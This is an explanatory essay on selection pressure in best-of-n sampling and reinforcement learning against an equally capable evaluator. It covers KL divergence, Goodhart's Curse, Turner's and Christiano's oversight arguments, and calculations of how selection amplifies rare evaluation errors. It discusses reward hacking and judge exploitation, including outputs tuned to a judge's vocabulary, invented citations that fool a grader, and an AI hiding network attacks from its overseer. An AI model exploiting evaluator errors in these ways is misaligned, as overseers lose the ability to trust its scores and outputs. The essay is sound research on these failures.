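# Selection pressure versus evaluator capability in best-of-n sampling and reinforcement learning

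## The question, best-of-n sampling and how selection pressure is measured

Developers often improve an AI system's outputs by having a second system score them and favouring those that score well. Suppose a language model proposes answers to a moral question, such as whether a doctor may lie to a dying patient to spare them distress. An equally capable model scores each answer by how much people would approve of it on ideal reflection, meaning after they had learned the relevant facts and thought them through without haste or bias. The user receives the highest-scoring answer. Such a question has no answer key, so if the second model overrates a bad answer, no later step catches the mistake.

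With enough samples or training steps, will a system produce answers that an equally capable evaluator wrongly rates highly? One reason to expect this is that the search needs to find only one of the evaluator's mistakes. How soon that happens, if it does, depends on the strength of the selection pressure and on what "equally capable" means.

### Policy, evaluator, proxy score and true value

The *policy*, a term from reinforcement learning, is the system being optimized. For a language model, it is a probability distribution over outputs. A model that answers the same question a hundred times with random sampling will give some answers often and others once or never. The *reference policy* is this distribution before optimization. The *evaluator* is whatever scores the outputs. It is called a *judge* if it is a language model prompted or fine-tuned to assess outputs, and a *reward model*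 if it was trained to output a number, usually from records of which of two responses people preferred.

The *proxy score* is the number the evaluator assigns, and the *true value* is the quality that number should track. In the moral case, the true value is the approval people would give on ideal reflection, and the proxy score is a model's estimate of it. Researchers can rarely observe true value directly, so experiments replace it with a *gold evaluator*, either an answer key where one exists or a stronger model. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) used a reward model with 6 billion parameters as the gold evaluator and trained smaller ones, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, to imitate it.

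An inaccurate proxy score can cause harm only if its errors change the ranking of outputs. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (Wahi, 2026) gives the example of a score that exceeds the true value by the same constant everywhere. The ranking is still right, so picking the top scorer still picks the best output. *Exploitation* is a gain in proxy score that comes from errors that change the ranking and not from true value. It does not require cunning, because a procedure that merely keeps high-scoring outputs will keep those the evaluator overrated along with those it scored correctly. Wahi describes a production system in which a revised prompt raised the pass rate on one of a judge's checks from 23.1 to 80.0 per cent by adopting the judge's preferred vocabulary, while the system's precision at identifying defects did not change.

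*Overoptimization* is the worse regime, in which true value falls while the proxy score keeps rising. It often follows real improvement, so true value rises, peaks and then falls as optimization increases, but true value can also improve steadily or decline from the start. Overoptimization differs from overfitting, where a model does well on its training examples but badly on new ones. In *Over-Optimization and RLHF's Bad Reputation*, a lecture on reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), Lambert treats overoptimization as a failure of measurement, in which the policy scores well on new examples too, but the scores no longer reflect what users want.

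The general pattern is called Goodhart's law, after the economist Charles Goodhart, who observed that statistical regularities tend to collapse once people use them for control. The popular wording, "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure", comes from Keith Hoskin in 1996.

### Best-of-n sampling

Best-of-n is about the simplest way to optimize against an evaluator. For a given prompt it runs as follows:

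1. Draw n outputs independently from the reference policy.
2. Have the evaluator score each one.
3. Return the output with the highest proxy score, choosing at random among any that tie for first place.
4. Discard the rest.

With n = 16, the model in the moral case writes sixteen answers and the user sees one. The model's parameters never change, so the next question starts a new search from the same reference policy. The survey *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) classifies the procedure as a Monte Carlo search, or search by random sampling, and lists as advantages that it needs no extra training and works with almost any model. Each answer delivered requires n generations and n evaluations.

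Best-of-n sampling can compete with reinforcement learning. In a post on the mathematics of Goodhart's law, OpenAI researchers reported that the best-of-64 version of WebGPT, a question-answering model that browsed the web, outperformed the version trained with reinforcement learning. They suspected that this was partly because 64 attempts could visit more websites.

Best-of-n defines a new policy, the distribution of the outputs it returns, without changing the model. Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024), in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy*, proved that a selected output beats a fresh output from the reference policy at most n/(n + 1) of the time, counting a tie as half a win. The n candidates and the fresh output are n + 1 independent draws, each equally likely to score highest, and the selected output wins if the highest score is among the n candidates. At n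 = 16 the limit is 94 per cent. The evaluator decides which output wins, so this win rate does not measure true value.

### Reinforcement learning from a score

Reinforcement learning changes the model itself. At each training step, the policy produces several outputs for each prompt in a batch, the evaluator scores them, and an algorithm adjusts the model's parameters to make higher-scoring outputs more probable and lower-scoring ones less probable. Because the next step samples from the adjusted policy, small shifts accumulate, and outputs that the reference policy would almost never have produced can become routine. Wang (2026), in *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, trained small language models on grade-school mathematics with a judge's verdict as the only reward. Each step used eight problems with eight attempts at each, and the algorithm rewarded an attempt for scoring above the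 average of its group of eight. Runs lasted 150 to 250 steps, or 9,600 to 16,000 scored attempts.

### KL divergence

Both methods move the policy away from where it began, and the usual measure of how far is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. For a given prompt, let π₀(y) be the probability of output y under the reference policy and π(y) its probability under the optimized policy. Then

KL(π ‖ π₀) = Σ π(y) ln [π(y) / π₀(y)],

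where the sum runs over all outputs y. To read the formula, imagine drawing an output from the optimized policy, working out by what factor optimization has raised or lowered its probability, and taking the logarithm of that factor. KL is the average of this logarithm over many draws. It is zero when the two policies are identical and positive otherwise.

Natural logarithms give the KL in nats, and base-2 logarithms give it in bits; 1 nat is about 1.44 bits. A policy that keeps only the better half of the reference policy's outputs, in their old proportions, doubles the probability of each one it keeps. Its KL is ln 2, which is 0.69 nats or exactly 1 bit. If it keeps only the best thousandth, its KL is 6.91 nats.

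Many developers also include KL in the training objective. The algorithm then maximizes the average proxy score minus β times the KL, where β is a positive number the developers choose. This *KL penalty* lowers the objective when the policy moves away from the reference policy, and Lambert calls it the main tool against overoptimization in practice.

### The value for best-of-n

For best-of-n, KL depends on n alone, provided that no two scores tie. The derivation takes a few lines. Replace each output's score by its rank u, the fraction of the reference policy's outputs that score below it. The ranks of random outputs spread evenly between 0 and 1, so under the reference policy the probability density of u is 1 everywhere. Best-of-n keeps the largest of n such ranks. The largest lies below u only if all n do, which has probability uⁿ, and differentiating gives a density of n uⁿ⁻¹. This density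 is also the factor by which selection changes the probability of an output at rank u. Averaging its logarithm over the outputs that best-of-n returns gives

KL = ln n + (n − 1) × (average of ln u) = ln n − (n − 1)/n,

since the average of ln u for the largest of n ranks is −1/n.

The KL formula does not depend on the evaluator's quality. A scorer that ranks outputs in an arbitrary but fixed order gives the same KL as a perfect one, because the formula measures only how strongly selection acts, regardless of which outputs it favours.

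Researchers long treated the formula as exact. Beirami and colleagues showed that it is only an upper bound for a model with finitely many possible outputs. *Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models* (Mroueh, 2024) extended the bound to more general cases and gave conditions for equality. The main condition is that scores vary continuously, which rules out ties. Ties occur when two different outputs receive the same score or when the policy produces the same output twice. In Beirami and colleagues' simplest example, a model has two equally likely outputs, one better than the other. Best-of-n returns the better one with probability 1 − 1/2ⁿ, so KL never exceeds ln 2, while the formula grows without limit as n increases.

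For long free-text answers the formula is usually close, because any exact wording is very unlikely and duplicates are rare. For a prompt such as "What is the capital of France?" Beirami and colleagues found it loose at around twenty samples. Coarse scores can also make the formula loose. If a judge answers only yes or no, and approves a quarter of the reference policy's outputs, best-of-n cannot move the policy more than ln 4 (1.39 nats) from the reference, however large n becomes, because once the pool contains an approved output, extra samples cannot score higher.

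| n | KL in nats | KL in bits | log₂ n |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 1.84 | 2.65 | 4.00 |
| 64 | 3.17 | 4.58 | 6.00 |
| 1,000 | 5.91 | 8.52 | 9.97 |

The growth is slow, since ten times as many samples add roughly 2.3 nats. The OpenAI researchers calculated that reaching 10 nats would take about 60,000 samples per prompt.

The last column gives a looser quantity that people sometimes call "bits of selection". It goes back to *Measuring Optimization Power* (Yudkowsky, 2008), which proposed measuring an optimizer by log₂(1/p), where p is the fraction of all possible outcomes that are at least as good as the one it achieved. The best of n samples lands near the top 1/n of the distribution, which suggests log₂ n bits.

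The KL is lower than log₂ n bits, by an amount that approaches 1.44 bits as n grows, because best-of-n reaches the top 1/n only some of the time. With 64 samples, all of them miss the top sixty-fourth in about 37 per cent of searches. Sampling until an output lands in the top 1/n would give exactly log₂ n bits of KL. Beirami and colleagues also analyse this method, which takes n draws on average, though a single search may take many more. A claim about "six bits of selection" may therefore refer to best-of-64, whose KL is 4.58 bits, or to a policy that has moved by six bits of KL, which takes best-of-n about 170 samples.

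KL is a sensible gauge of selection pressure within one method, but it is misleading for comparing methods. Gao and colleagues found that reinforcement learning moves much further in KL than best-of-n, both in reaching its best gold score and in the decline that follows. A policy can drift during training in ways that don't affect the evaluator's score, and KL counts all of that drift, while a very small change in the right place can alter behaviour substantially. The two methods looked much more alike when Gao and colleagues plotted the gold score against the proxy score instead. So a training run that has moved 10 nats has not necessarily applied as much selection pressure as best-of-60,000 would. KL distance also doesn't determine how much damage is done. Wahi observes that a large move may go where the evaluator is accurate, and a small one may concentrate probability on a flaw that was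 close to the reference policy all along.

### What "equally capable" can mean

An evaluator can match a policy in at least four ways: it can be the same model, be the same size, solve the task equally often, or be equally good at telling right outputs from wrong ones. Measurements show that an evaluator can match a policy in one of these ways but not in another.

Using one model as both policy and judge guarantees equal size and knowledge, but not equal effort. Wang's judges had to give a verdict in a single token (the unit of text a language model produces at each step), without reasoning, whereas the policies could write up to 256 tokens of working. A model that is likely to write a faulty argument may also be likely to accept it. In *When Does Verification Pay Off?*, Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025) tested 37 models on nine benchmarks, with models checking their own answers, those of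 models in the same family, and those of unrelated models. Among the 21 models with post-training (the tuning that follows a model's initial training on text), the better solvers were more likely to accept wrong answers from themselves or their own family, and slightly less likely to accept wrong answers from other families. This is a correlation across models under light selection, but it is a reason to treat using the same model in both roles as a special case rather than the purest form of equal capability.

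A model's size, usually measured by its number of parameters, is easy to look up but is a rather weak indicator of capability. *Cross-Model Disagreement as a Label-Free Correctness Signal* (2026) lists four models with 7 or 8 billion parameters and accuracies of 0.39 (OLMo-7B), 0.59 (Qwen-7B), 0.66 (Mistral-7B) and 0.67 (Llama-3-8B).

Equal accuracy at solving the task is an inadequate standard for comparing a policy with its judge, as one of Wang's pairings shows. The policy and the judge came from the same model family and each had 1.5 billion parameters. The policy solved 61 per cent of a set of held-out problems and the judge solved 60.5 per cent. Before any training against the judge began, Wang set its threshold to accept 80 per cent of the policy's correct answers. At that setting, the judge also accepted 55.5 per cent of the wrong ones.

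The second percentage is the judge's *false-positive rate*. The difference between the two, 24.5 percentage points here, is one measure of *discrimination*, or how well the judge separates right outputs from wrong ones. Another is AUC (area under the curve), the probability that a randomly chosen right output scores higher than a randomly chosen wrong one. This judge's AUC was 0.677, where random scoring would give 0.5 and a perfect judge would get 1.

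Solving and judging are nevertheless related. In *Is Mathematical Problem-Solving Expertise in Large Language Models Associated with Assessment Performance?* (2026), each model found the first wrong step in a solution 34 to 46 percentage points more often on problems it had solved than on problems it had failed. *S2J* (2025) reports that stronger solvers make stronger judges, but also that models often misjudge answers to problems they can solve, which it calls the solve-to-judge gap. *Variation in Verification* (2025) finds that the two skills rise together most consistently on problems of medium difficulty, and much less consistently on easy and hard ones.

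Judging can also be the easier task. In *Hard2Verify* (2025), three models checked their own step-by-step solutions to difficult mathematics problems, and their verdicts agreed with human annotators more often than their steps were correct. A model that approved every step would have agreed with the annotators only as often as its steps were correct, so these models must have caught some of their own errors. The agreement rate doesn't measure how many errors they let through, which is what matters under selection.

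Papers differ in how they measure the *capability gap*, the difference in ability between evaluator and policy. *Cross-Model Disagreement* subtracts one model's solving accuracy from the other's. Wang compares the judge's AUC with the policy's solving accuracy, after putting both on a log-odds scale. For the pair of 1.5-billion-parameter models, the gap is practically zero by the first method and about 0.3 in the judge's favour by the second.

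Discrimination comes closest to what selection acts on, because a search can exploit only outputs that the evaluator ranks wrongly. But an evaluator's discrimination varies with the outputs it is judging. The same judge had an AUC of 0.677 on the larger policy's answers and 0.740 on answers from a policy a third the size, and optimization changes which outputs the judge has to tell apart.

Measuring discrimination also requires an independent way to know which outputs are right. This exists for mathematics but not for moral questions, where a developer can establish only that the evaluator is the same model as the policy, or the same size. The developer has to assume that the evaluator is good at recognizing answers that people would reject on ideal reflection.

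## The case for expecting search to defeat an equal evaluator, and the objections

The best-known arguments that search will defeat an evaluator come from two AI safety researchers, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Alex Turner. Both had superintelligent systems in mind, but their reasoning also applies to best-of-n sampling and reinforcement learning. Call an output *overrated* if the evaluator scores it above its true value by more than a developer would tolerate, and *honest* otherwise. The argument then has four premises:

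1. The evaluator makes mistakes, so some possible outputs are overrated.
2. The policy can produce some of these overrated outputs, either from the start or after training has changed it.
3. At least one overrated output within the policy's reach scores higher than the best honest output within its reach.
4. The search favours high scores, whatever their cause.

If all four hold, enough search will return an overrated output. In best-of-n, the probability that the pool contains an output scoring higher than every honest one approaches 1 as n grows. When the pool contains such an output, best-of-n cannot select an honest one.

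Suppose, in the moral case, that the judge gives extra credit to answers citing a survey of dying patients but doesn't check that the survey exists. A few of the policy's answers invent one, and these score higher than the most careful answer without a survey. A set of sixteen answers may include none of these, but a large enough set almost certainly will, and the user will then receive an answer that relies on an invented survey.

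None of the premises depends on how capable the evaluator is relative to the policy. A better evaluator may make fewer mistakes, make them on stranger outputs, or overrate bad outputs by less. Any of these would increase the search required, and could even make a premise false, but equal capability guarantees none of them. Turner wrote in 2022 that he was about 95 per cent confident that nobody would train an evaluator that was secure against a system at its own level, and about 90 per cent confident even for an evaluator reasonably smarter than the system. These were personal estimates, unsupported by experiments.

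The argument depends largely on the premise that some mistakes outscore every honest output, which does not always hold. A judge that answers only yes or no cannot rank a wrong answer above a right one that it also accepts. More samples then raise the chance that some answer passes, but they do not change the proportion of wrong answers among those that pass.

Selection alone picks out the invented survey, so the policy does not have to intend the exploit or understand why it works. Intent and ability can still make exploitation more likely. *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* (2023), from the research organisation FAR AI, considers a helper model used to train or check a main system. Exploitation is more likely if the helper supplies the training signal or if the main system has become aware of its situation, and it also depends on the main system's ability. It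 is less likely if the main system is trained toward a goal largely independent of the helper's output. An evaluator whose score drives the search is at greater risk of being exploited.

### Goodhart's Curse

Yudkowsky's *Goodhart's Curse* begins the argument with auctions. Suppose an item is worth $10 to every bidder, and each bids $10 plus a random error that is as likely to be positive as negative. Every bidder is right on average, but the winner is probably someone who bid too much. Economists call this the winner's curse. The optimizer's curse extends it to any agent that estimates the value of several actions and takes the one with the highest estimate. Even if each estimate is right on average, the chosen action's estimate is probably too high.

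The damage can be severe when some estimates are much less reliable than others. In Yudkowsky's example, an agent chooses among ten actions. Five have a true value of 10, and the agent's estimates of them have a standard deviation of 2. The other five have a true value of −20, and the estimates have a standard deviation of 100. The highest estimate among the good five will usually be around 12, and the estimate for each bad action has about a 37 per cent chance of exceeding that. The agent therefore picks a bad action about nine times in ten, although none of its estimates is biased.

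Yudkowsky uses the name "Goodhart's Curse" for the combination of this effect and Goodhart's law. A system that maximizes a proxy score tends to find outputs whose scores exceed their true value, even without aiming for them, because very high scores are disproportionately common where the evaluator overestimates. The average error of the selected output grows with the number of options. Yudkowsky argues that the same holds when a system follows a gradient instead of comparing options one by one, since gradient ascent also amplifies overestimates.

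One remedy is to distrust very high estimates, using prior knowledge of how good options tend to be and how noisy the estimates are. In the ten-action example, an agent that knew which estimates were unreliable would discount them and choose well. Yudkowsky replies that this knowledge may contain errors, and that a wide enough search will find options that those errors make look better than they are.

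The curse implies only that the winner is probably overrated, not that it is bad. Yudkowsky concedes that nobody has convincingly stated the exact conditions under which the curse applies, and he gives a case where selection does no harm. If true value and proxy score are jointly normal and positively correlated, the highest-scoring output is worse than it looks, but choosing it is still the best strategy and probably yields a very good output. *All I know is Goodhart* reaches a similar result for an agent that considers every possible error in its proxy exactly as likely as the opposite error. The errors cancel in expectation, so maximizing the proxy is still the agent's best strategy. In *Against Proxy Optimization*, the philosopher Sven Neth also treats the harm as arising only under certain conditions.

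Search does harm only if the evaluator's errors are unusually large in some part of the space that the search can reach. Yudkowsky illustrates this with early web search engines, which ranked pages partly by how often they contained the search term. This worked at first for someone looking for an omelet recipe, because pages that often used the word "omelet" tended to be about omelets. Pages that repeated the word endlessly would have ranked highest, but nobody wrote them until a high ranking was worth money to spammers. The ranking method's apparent accuracy on the pages people happened to write gave little indication of its accuracy on pages written to rank highly. Similarly, a judge's accuracy on the reference policy's ordinary answers may reveal little about its accuracy on the answers that survive selection.

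Yudkowsky has applied the same reasoning to human evaluators. He imagines an AI that produces sentences, which a person rates for how valuable they seem. People evolved among others who were trying to persuade them, so they can probably detect bad arguments well enough when the persuader is roughly as capable as they are. A system that searches much harder than a human persuader will exceed what that ability evolved to withstand. If this is right, equal capability protects an evaluator only up to the intensity of search that the evaluator has adapted to. One commenter replied that developers do not need to search that hard, because they could stop at roughly human-level performance and run many copies of the model. Yudkowsky does not estimate how much search is too much, so his argument does not rule this out.

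### Turner's case against optimizing evaluations

Turner went further in *Don't design agents which exploit adversarial inputs* (2022) and in follow-up essays later that year, arguing that developers should not build agents whose goal is a high evaluation at all. In his terms, an actor proposes plans and a grader scores them. An actor that aims for the highest possible grade has a reason to look for plans that fool the grader. Turner compares a child who cares about doing things that his mother would evaluate as working hard with a child who simply cares about working hard. Only the first gains by deceiving his mother, or his mental picture of her.

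In the comments on these posts, Wei Dai compared such a grader to a charitable funder. Funders receive many proposals, some written to manipulate them, and respond by improving how they evaluate proposals rather than concluding that grant-making is doomed. Turner agreed that funders should improve their evaluations when manipulative applicants already exist, but thought it foolish to add such applicants to a system designed from scratch.

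Rohin Shah, another AI safety researcher, objected that an agent with goals of its own faces much the same problem. Suppose an AI values diamonds and finds a cheaper way to make them that leaves some impurities. It must decide how impure a stone can be and still count as a diamond. Any agent that keeps looking for better plans will keep producing such borderline cases, so its planning is also a search for errors in its own concept of a diamond. A defender of Turner's view replied that such an agent wants to avoid these errors, whereas an agent that seeks high grades wants to find them. Shah answered that this helps only if the developers instilled the right concept. If they accidentally rewarded pictures of diamonds during training, the agent will pursue pictures just as persistently, and the developers will see it as exploiting an error.

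Dai pointed out that people invent or join cults and extreme ideologies even though each person considers only a limited range of ideas. Turner attributed most such cases to manipulation by others, but Dai thought many arose when people sincerely tried to answer hard questions for themselves. If Dai is right, a modest search can defeat even an evaluator who is trying to be right.

Turner's argument does not transfer directly to best-of-n or reinforcement learning. It is about agents that want high scores, and about searches over all possible plans. He explicitly set aside the use of scores as training rewards, because a model trained that way does not necessarily come to want high scores. In best-of-n the model has no such goal, but the procedure returns the highest-scoring of n candidates. Turner says he usually considers at most three plans, which is close to best-of-3, and expects only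 small errors from doing so. As n grows, the procedure gets closer to the exhaustive search he warns against.

### Making the evaluator stronger

Some critics accept that evaluators make mistakes but argue that developers can keep the evaluator ahead of the search. Their simplest argument is that checking an answer is often easier than producing it. Hard2Verify found that models catch some of their own errors in difficult mathematics. One commenter on Yudkowsky's argument expected no exploitation if a system produced single steps of a mathematical proof and the evaluator judged each step separately. A harder theorem needs more steps, but the steps need not become harder to check. Debate training, in which models argue before a judge, is an attempt to break other questions into parts that the judge can check.

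Some kinds of checking are hard, though. Paul Christiano, who helped to develop RLHF, gives the example of an AI asked for original art. The AI can easily copy an obscure picture, but an overseer who wants to rule out copying may have to compare the result with everything the AI has seen. *Informed oversight*, an entry in Arbital's online encyclopaedia covering AI alignment, concludes that oversight can be difficult even when the overseer is smarter than the agent. The overseer's reward gives the agent the right incentive only if it is an *efficient* estimate of true value relative to the agent, meaning roughly that the agent cannot predict where the estimate is wrong. A less capable agent may still know one decisive fact that the overseer lacks. Selection can defeat the overseer even without such a fact, because it can favour errors that neither party could have predicted.

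A developer can also give the evaluator more computation. Turner considers an extreme version, in which enhanced humans spend 5,000 years assessing how many diamonds a single plan would produce. He argues that some of the enormous number of possible plans will impair the evaluators' thinking and make them return a huge number too early. Dai replied that he would spend the first 4,999 years improving himself and his AI assistants without looking at the plan, and would then refuse to give a score if he still doubted that he could judge it safely. Turner answered that this fails too unless the whole procedure is perfectly robust.

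An evaluator does not have to be perfectly robust to withstand a limited search. As Shah pointed out, it can have errors and still be robust enough that the agent it judges cannot exploit them. Refusing to score uncertain outputs also helps, provided that the evaluator is uncertain about the outputs it would misjudge. Yudkowsky identifies the weakness in a similar proposal, that an AI should avoid actions when it is uncertain about their value. This removes the errors that the system flags as uncertain but leaves its confident errors, so the search will favour those. A system cautious enough to exclude every possible error might never act.

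More computation also costs money. Christiano notes that if an overseer costs ten times as much to run as the policy, developers have to consult it on less than a tenth of the policy's runs. In best-of-n with a fixed budget, a more expensive judge means a smaller n. The better judge and the lower selection pressure both make exploitation less likely, but the developer gives up some of the improvement that a larger sample would have brought.

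### Letting the evaluator see the reasoning

Christiano's proposals for training AI from an overseer's approval try to remove the agent's advantage in knowledge. He requires the overseer to know every particular thing the agent knows, which is more demanding than being generally more capable. In one of his examples, an AI protects a computer network and receives a high reward whenever the network appears not to have been attacked. If the AI understands something about the network that the overseer does not, it can earn the reward by hiding attacks. Training on large amounts of data gives an agent many small pieces of knowledge, and Christiano sees no obvious guarantee that the overseer's procedure will capture them all.

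*Informed oversight* discusses showing the overseer the agent's thought process as well as its action, so that the overseer can use all the agent's information. But the overseer must then understand something about how the agent's mind works. Christiano also raised the possibility of training the agent to give an informative explanation along with each action. Saunders points out in *Informed Oversight through Generalizing Explanations* that a good explanation would sometimes lower the overseer's score for the action, which gives the agent an incentive not to provide one. If the explanation affects the score, it is also another output for the search to optimize.

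Using the same model as policy and judge partly meets Christiano's requirement, because both start with the same knowledge. In reinforcement learning, however, the judge falls behind as the policy changes unless developers update it too.

Even full access to an agent's reasoning may fail to expose an exploit. In a discussion of Christiano's work, one participant described an agent whose line of thought has nothing to do with its overseer but happens to trigger a flaw in the evaluation. Training reinforces that thinking because it scores well. An overseer reading the agent's thoughts for signs of an attack would find nothing, because the pressure towards the flaw comes from the training process. Another participant replied that training proceeds in small steps, so an overseer who checks regularly should notice the problem developing. The first participant answered that a training process with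 enough computation might still find every flaw eventually, and that future methods might not move in small steps. To catch exploits of this kind, the overseer has to recognise that the output is bad on its merits, and its ability to do that was already in doubt.

### Retraining and reach

Developers can also revise the evaluator. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (2020) models a person who gives a robot a proxy for what the person values. The person reliably ends up worse off than at the start if the robot optimizes one fixed proxy indefinitely, but can benefit, at least in theory, by revising the proxy at regular intervals in response to what has happened. In practice, developers can collect outputs that the evaluator overrated, correct the scores and retrain the evaluator on them. Each round removes some of the errors that the policy could exploit.

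Retraining works only if someone notices the errors. The person in the model can respond because they know what they value and can see what the robot has done. If nobody can tell that an output is overrated, it may enter the training data as a good example and strengthen the mistake.

Christiano has also asked why only the policy should improve. If training lets a planning system handle situations beyond its training examples, it should do the same for the systems that supervise it. This is a good reply to the assumption that evaluators will fall further behind, but it doesn't settle whether search defeats an equal evaluator, because that argument doesn't require the policy to be ahead.

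Another objection accepts that the evaluator has errors but holds that the policy will never produce the outputs that expose them. One commenter compared a delivery robot with a language model. The robot could in principle fool its judge by writing a persuasive argument on the pavement, but robots being trained to deliver parcels never do this, so selection cannot favour it. A language model, however, already produces arguments as its ordinary output. Turner also expected little trouble when the set of possible actions is small, but thought that three paragraphs of English gave a capable agent enough room to find seriously deceptive text.

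I think the argument is least complete on how much search is needed to find an exploit. Its conclusion holds for "enough" search, but the premises don't establish whether that means a hundred samples or more than anyone could ever draw. An exploit that occurs once in a trillion outputs makes no practical difference to best-of-16. Reinforcement learning complicates this because it can make a once-rare type of output common, and small exploits can then lead to larger ones. The amount of search needed has to be calculated from the frequency of errors or measured by experiment.

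A developer can also restrict the search deliberately. Yudkowsky discussed mild optimization, in which a system stops well short of the maximum, and conservative strategies, in which it stays close to examples that people have approved. Both reduce the number of errors a search will encounter, but he warned that the search could settle on plans that exploit a flaw in the definition of "mild" or "conservative". Dai worried that a developer who accepts such limits may lose to a competitor who does not. Turner disagreed, arguing that an unrestricted search wastes effort producing deceptive plans and then defending against them.

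### Stating human values and surviving optimization

By 2023, language models could sensibly answer many moral questions, and some people took this as evidence that an adequate evaluator of human values was within reach. Matthew Barnett argued for this view in *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument* (2023), using GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model. He argued that researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which Yudkowsky co-founded, had expected two separate difficulties: writing down a function that captures human values, and making an AI care about that function. He thought GPT-4 showed that the first was easier than they had believed. He expected that developers would soon be able to ask a model whether an outcome was good or bad and get answers about as reliable as an ordinary person's.

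Barnett said he was not accusing MIRI of having expected AI to remain ignorant of human values. A system might understand people's values but lie about them or stay silent, whereas GPT-4 would state its judgments openly, in a form that others could use. He also considered the demand for better-than-human moral judgment unreasonable and inconsistent with MIRI's earlier writing.

Barnett treats two descriptions of the problem as equivalent, and the disagreement is about whether they are. In the first, the function must reflect human values with high fidelity, which he explains as matching the judgments of ordinary people fairly accurately. In the second, a system must be able to optimize the function safely. He suggests that one could hypothetically connect such a function to a general-purpose maximizer and get a benevolent AI. If Goodhart's Curse applies, a function can be accurate in Barnett's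 sense and still be unsafe to optimize. It may agree with people on nearly every outcome they would think to ask about, yet give its highest score to one they would find appalling.

One critic argued that the more optimization power a system has, the more exactly its objective must be right, so values specified at an ordinary human level would not be enough for optimization far above human level. Another doubted that GPT-4's good answers to everyday questions showed it could pick out concepts that remain worth pursuing under strong optimization. Barnett replied that if ordinary people can do this, GPT-4 very nearly can too, and that later models would fix most of the remaining faults.

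Barnett's comparison with people helps his case less than it seems to. Ordinary people's moral judgments hold up reasonably well against the arguments they meet in daily life, but those arguments have seldom been picked from thousands of candidates because they worked best on the person hearing them. Even if GPT-4 judges as well as a person does, that doesn't show how either would fare under that kind of selection.

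In a review about a year later, Barnett restated his main point as one about behaviour. Earlier writers had feared that an AI would pursue a badly specified goal literally and to the extreme, but language models usually did what their users meant. This is evidence against one version of the older worry, but it concerns models in ordinary use. Even if a model interprets requests sensibly, a search over its moral scores can still find answers that it overrates.

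### No answer key for idealized approval

Nobody can complete the experiment that could settle the disagreement with Barnett. Researchers would have to sample many answers to moral questions, let a model pick the best, and count how often it picked one that people would reject on ideal reflection. They can't make that count because moral questions have no answer key to check the picks against.

For the same reason, a developer cannot tell when overoptimization begins, and retraining loses its main source of information. Developers can ask people for their present opinions, but ideal reflection matters most where it would change those opinions. If a judge has learned to predict what raters approve of today, it will repeat the raters' errors, and tests against those raters will not reveal these errors.

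Selection makes this harder because it favours unusual answers. Suppose best-of-1,000 returns a surprising argument that the doctor may lie, and the judge scores it above every conventional answer. The argument may be a real moral insight that people would accept after long thought, or it may be a clever mistake. Either would look surprising at first and score highly. A developer who accepts surprising answers therefore has no protection against exploitation, but rejecting them all would lose the benefit of idealization.

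There may also be no single correct standard. Dai has said that he does not know what his own idealized values are, and so does not know what it would mean to approximate them. Different ways of reflecting might lead the same person to different conclusions. In that case, some of the judge's scores would be neither right nor wrong until someone specified which way of reflecting counts.

Specifying it introduces another source of error. Yudkowsky gives the example of developers who define human values by reference to human brains. While the AI knows little about brains, it is unsure what the definition implies and treats people's objections as evidence. Once it has learned enough to resolve the uncertainty, it finds that the definition favours giving people heroin, because that is what their brains most want. From then on, it learns nothing new about its goal when people shout "stop!" The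 fault is in the definition, so a more capable evaluator would only apply it more accurately.

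## How selection makes rare evaluation errors common

The amount of search needed to defeat an evaluator depends on how often the policy produces outputs that the evaluator overrates. In the simplest case, the reference policy makes a certain error with probability e on a given prompt, and the evaluator scores that error above everything else the policy can write. A single sample avoids the error with probability 1 − e, and n independent samples all avoid it with probability (1 − e)ⁿ. Best-of-n returns the error if even one sample contains it, which happens with probability

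1 − (1 − e)ⁿ.

Suppose the error is an answer that cites an invented survey in response to the question about the dying patient. If one answer in a hundred does this, best-of-64 returns such an answer 47 per cent of the time. If only one in 10,000 does, best-of-64 returns one 0.6 per cent of the time, but best-of-10,000 returns one 63 per cent of the time.

| Frequency of the error | n = 64 | n = 1,000 | n = 10,000 |
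|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 47% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.6% | 9.5% | 63% |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 0.006% | 0.1% | 1.0% |

When n is much smaller than 1/e, where e is the error's rate in single samples, selection makes the error about n times as frequent. If the error occurs in one of every 10,000 samples, a service that answers a million questions would give users about 100 wrong answers of this kind with single samples and about 6,400 with best-of-64. Once n exceeds 1/e, most selected answers contain the error.

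The probability e is the chance that the policy writes something the evaluator overrates, so it depends on both. *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (2026) found on three sets of programming problems that a model's accuracy on a single attempt correlates with how often its wrong programs pass the tests.

The probability e also varies from prompt to prompt, and its average alone does not determine how often selection returns an error. If every prompt has a 1 per cent error rate, best-of-64 returns the error 47 per cent of the time. If half the prompts have a rate of 2 per cent and the rest have none, the average is still 1 per cent, but best-of-64 returns the error only 36 per cent of the time. If all the errors fall on 1 per cent of prompts, where every output contains one, best-of-64 returns the error 1 per cent of the time, the same as without selection.

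### Errors that do not score highest

The formula requires the error to outscore everything else. Gui, Shao and colleagues (2026), in *Whether or Where?*, analyse the general case by looking at where outputs rank in the evaluator's scores. The average true value of the selected output is

V(n) = ∫ Q(u) n uⁿ⁻¹ du,

where u runs from 0 to 1 and Q(u) is the average true value of outputs at rank u. The weight n uⁿ⁻¹ is the density that gives best-of-n its KL, and it piles up near u = 1 as n grows. At n = 64, 47 per cent of selected outputs come from the top 1 per cent of scores, by the same arithmetic as before. An evaluator's accuracy on the other 99 per cent of outputs then matters for only about half of the results.

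Suppose instead that the errors rank between the 98th and 99th percentiles and honest outputs make up the top 1 per cent. Best-of-n then returns an error with probability 0.99ⁿ − 0.98ⁿ. This probability rises to about 25 per cent at n = 69 and then falls, reaching 0.7 per cent at n = 500, because a larger pool nearly always contains an honest output that scores higher. As n keeps growing, only errors at the very top of the evaluator's ranking continue to be selected often.

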